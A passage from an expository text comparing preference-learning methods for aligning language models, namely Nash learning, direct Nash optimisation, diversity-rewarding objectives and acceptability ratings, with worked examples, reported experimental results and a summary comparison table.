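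In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 to compare six Nash-MD policies with an RLHF policy. The best Nash-MD policy won 59.8% of the time, and the other five, which used different weights for the rival in training, won between 28.4% and 56.1%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, since the two relied on different learned models and the settings were not closely tuned.

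Nash learning can handle cyclic preferences, but it doesn't always give each group's preferred answer a share of the output. In the earlier example where 60% of judges ranked A first and 40% ranked it last, A beats each rival, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives A. It would also leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer the answer without it. The policy has to mix answers only when no single answer beats all the others. Nash learning does offer a more stable rule. With an accurate preference model, its result doesn't depend on how often labellers compared each pair, and A still wins if an answer that nobody ranks first is added.

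### A test of direct Nash optimisation

Direct Nash optimisation pursues the same goal with updates like DPO's. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues reimplemented its practical version and tested it on two small models in 2024, as reported in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. The team paired answers rated at least 5 with clearly worse ones, mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds, and ran DPO with the current policy as the reference model.

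The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o also as judge.

| Model | Before training | Offline DPO | Direct Nash optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

The gains are large, but they provide little evidence about Nash learning. The practical method gives each answer in a round a single rating, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, and the ability to represent them was the motivation for the theory. The theory's guarantee also applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, but Tsai and colleagues tested only individual policies. They state that they did not test cyclic preferences and had no human judges.

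The method tested is closer to repeated DPO with fresh answers and a strong teacher. The teacher's own answers seem to matter a great deal. In a separate set of runs with Llama, removing them lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, about the level of offline DPO. The models also wrote longer answers, with Mistral's average growing from 1,375 characters to 7,506, and the rating step did not control for length. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, and some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's bias toward answers that resemble its own.

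Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the rater with larger open-weight models. This kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral, so most of the gain does not depend on GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o was still the judge, however, so an independent judge would be the most useful addition.

### Rewarding variety

Even when one person would accept many answers to a prompt, a small difference in score can lead the model to produce almost exclusively one of them. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses this by changing which answers go into the preference pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then picks the most unusual answer above a quality threshold as the preferred one and the most ordinary answer below the threshold as the rejected one. Standard DPO then trains the model on this pair.

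Suppose a model writes eight metaphors for time, and five of them compare it to a river. If three of the river metaphors and one comparing time to a thief pass the threshold, the method uses the thief metaphor as the chosen answer, even if a river metaphor scored highest. The rejected answer is one of the two river metaphors that didn't pass. The method needs a measure of how unusual each answer is, but no new human labels. It increased the diversity of attributes by 45.6% when models invented fictional people and the diversity of stories by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

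*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards variety during online training. A classifier judges which answers mean much the same thing, and each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers it differs from. In the metaphor example, a river metaphor with a quality of 0.9 differs from three of the other seven answers, so its reward is 0.39. A thief metaphor with a quality of 0.7 differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.7. Gibberish also differs from all the others, but its quality is zero, so its reward is zero. Adding the two parts instead would give gibberish a reward of 1, more than the 0.93 for a river metaphor with a quality of 0.5.

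These methods can teach a model to be odd for the sake of it. The quality score limits this only to the extent that the reward model distinguishes original ideas from gimmicks. Varied samples also may not reflect the range of people's views, since ten original arguments can all support the same political party. The methods therefore suit stories and brainstorming better than contested questions. They may not help someone who asks once and wants one good answer.

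Another option is to rate whether each answer is acceptable, without ranking the acceptable ones. Chua and colleagues collected such ratings for three answers to each of 107 prompts. A majority of raters accepted the first answer on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. When Chua and colleagues reduced the ratings to one winner per prompt, the first answer won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14, so the first answer's apparent dominance came from the counting rule.

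If every acceptable answer earned 1 and every other answer 0, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective would keep the acceptable answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. Ten equally likely good poems would each stay at 10%, whereas in the earlier example a slightly favoured answer got 86%. But the policy would no longer learn to prefer an excellent poem to a passable one. The reward also can't restore variety that the reference model has lost.

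### How the methods differ

| Method | What a label means | Treatment of disagreement | What counts as success | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Evidence about a common score | Averages it | A high average score near the reference model | Judges' overall choices |
| DPO | Evidence about a common, implicit score | Averages it | The same as RLHF | Judges' overall choices |
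| Reward distributions | A comparison of two uncertain scores | Records it as a spread | A high mean, or a high score in the worst cases | Prediction accuracy, jailbreak tests |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A group's preference | Separates groups, averages within them | The worst-served group does well | Win rates for each group |
| Personal reward models | One person's preference | Separates people | That person likes the answers | That person's choices |
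| Nash learning | A vote between two answers | Keeps the win rates, including cycles | No rival wins more than half the time | Win rates between policies |
| Rubrics and checklists | A judgement of one quality | Moves it into the weights | A high total across criteria | Scores on criteria, overall choices |
| Variety objectives | Evidence of quality | Usually averages it | Good answers that differ from each other | Quality and variety over many samples |

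RLHF and DPO train a policy differently, but a preference label means the same thing in both. In practice, direct Nash optimisation is close to online DPO. Reward distributions and rubrics differ from RLHF mainly in degree if the developer reduces the distribution or the criteria to one fixed number before training the policy. That number may reflect more information or more caution, but the policy is still trained on one ranking of answers for everyone.

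Recording who cast each vote lets a developer check how well each group or person fares, which no reweighting of anonymous votes can fully replace. Variety objectives also change the method substantively, because they judge a set of answers together instead of one at a time.

Nash learning changes the target too, but the change often has no effect. If Bradley–Terry scores describe people's choices exactly and one answer scores highest, both RLHF and Nash learning favour that answer when the KL penalty is weak. They can favour different answers when preferences form a cycle, or when the majority's favourite has a lower average win rate than another answer. Nobody knows how often either happens among answers to the same prompt, so it is hard to say how much replacing scores would help in practice.
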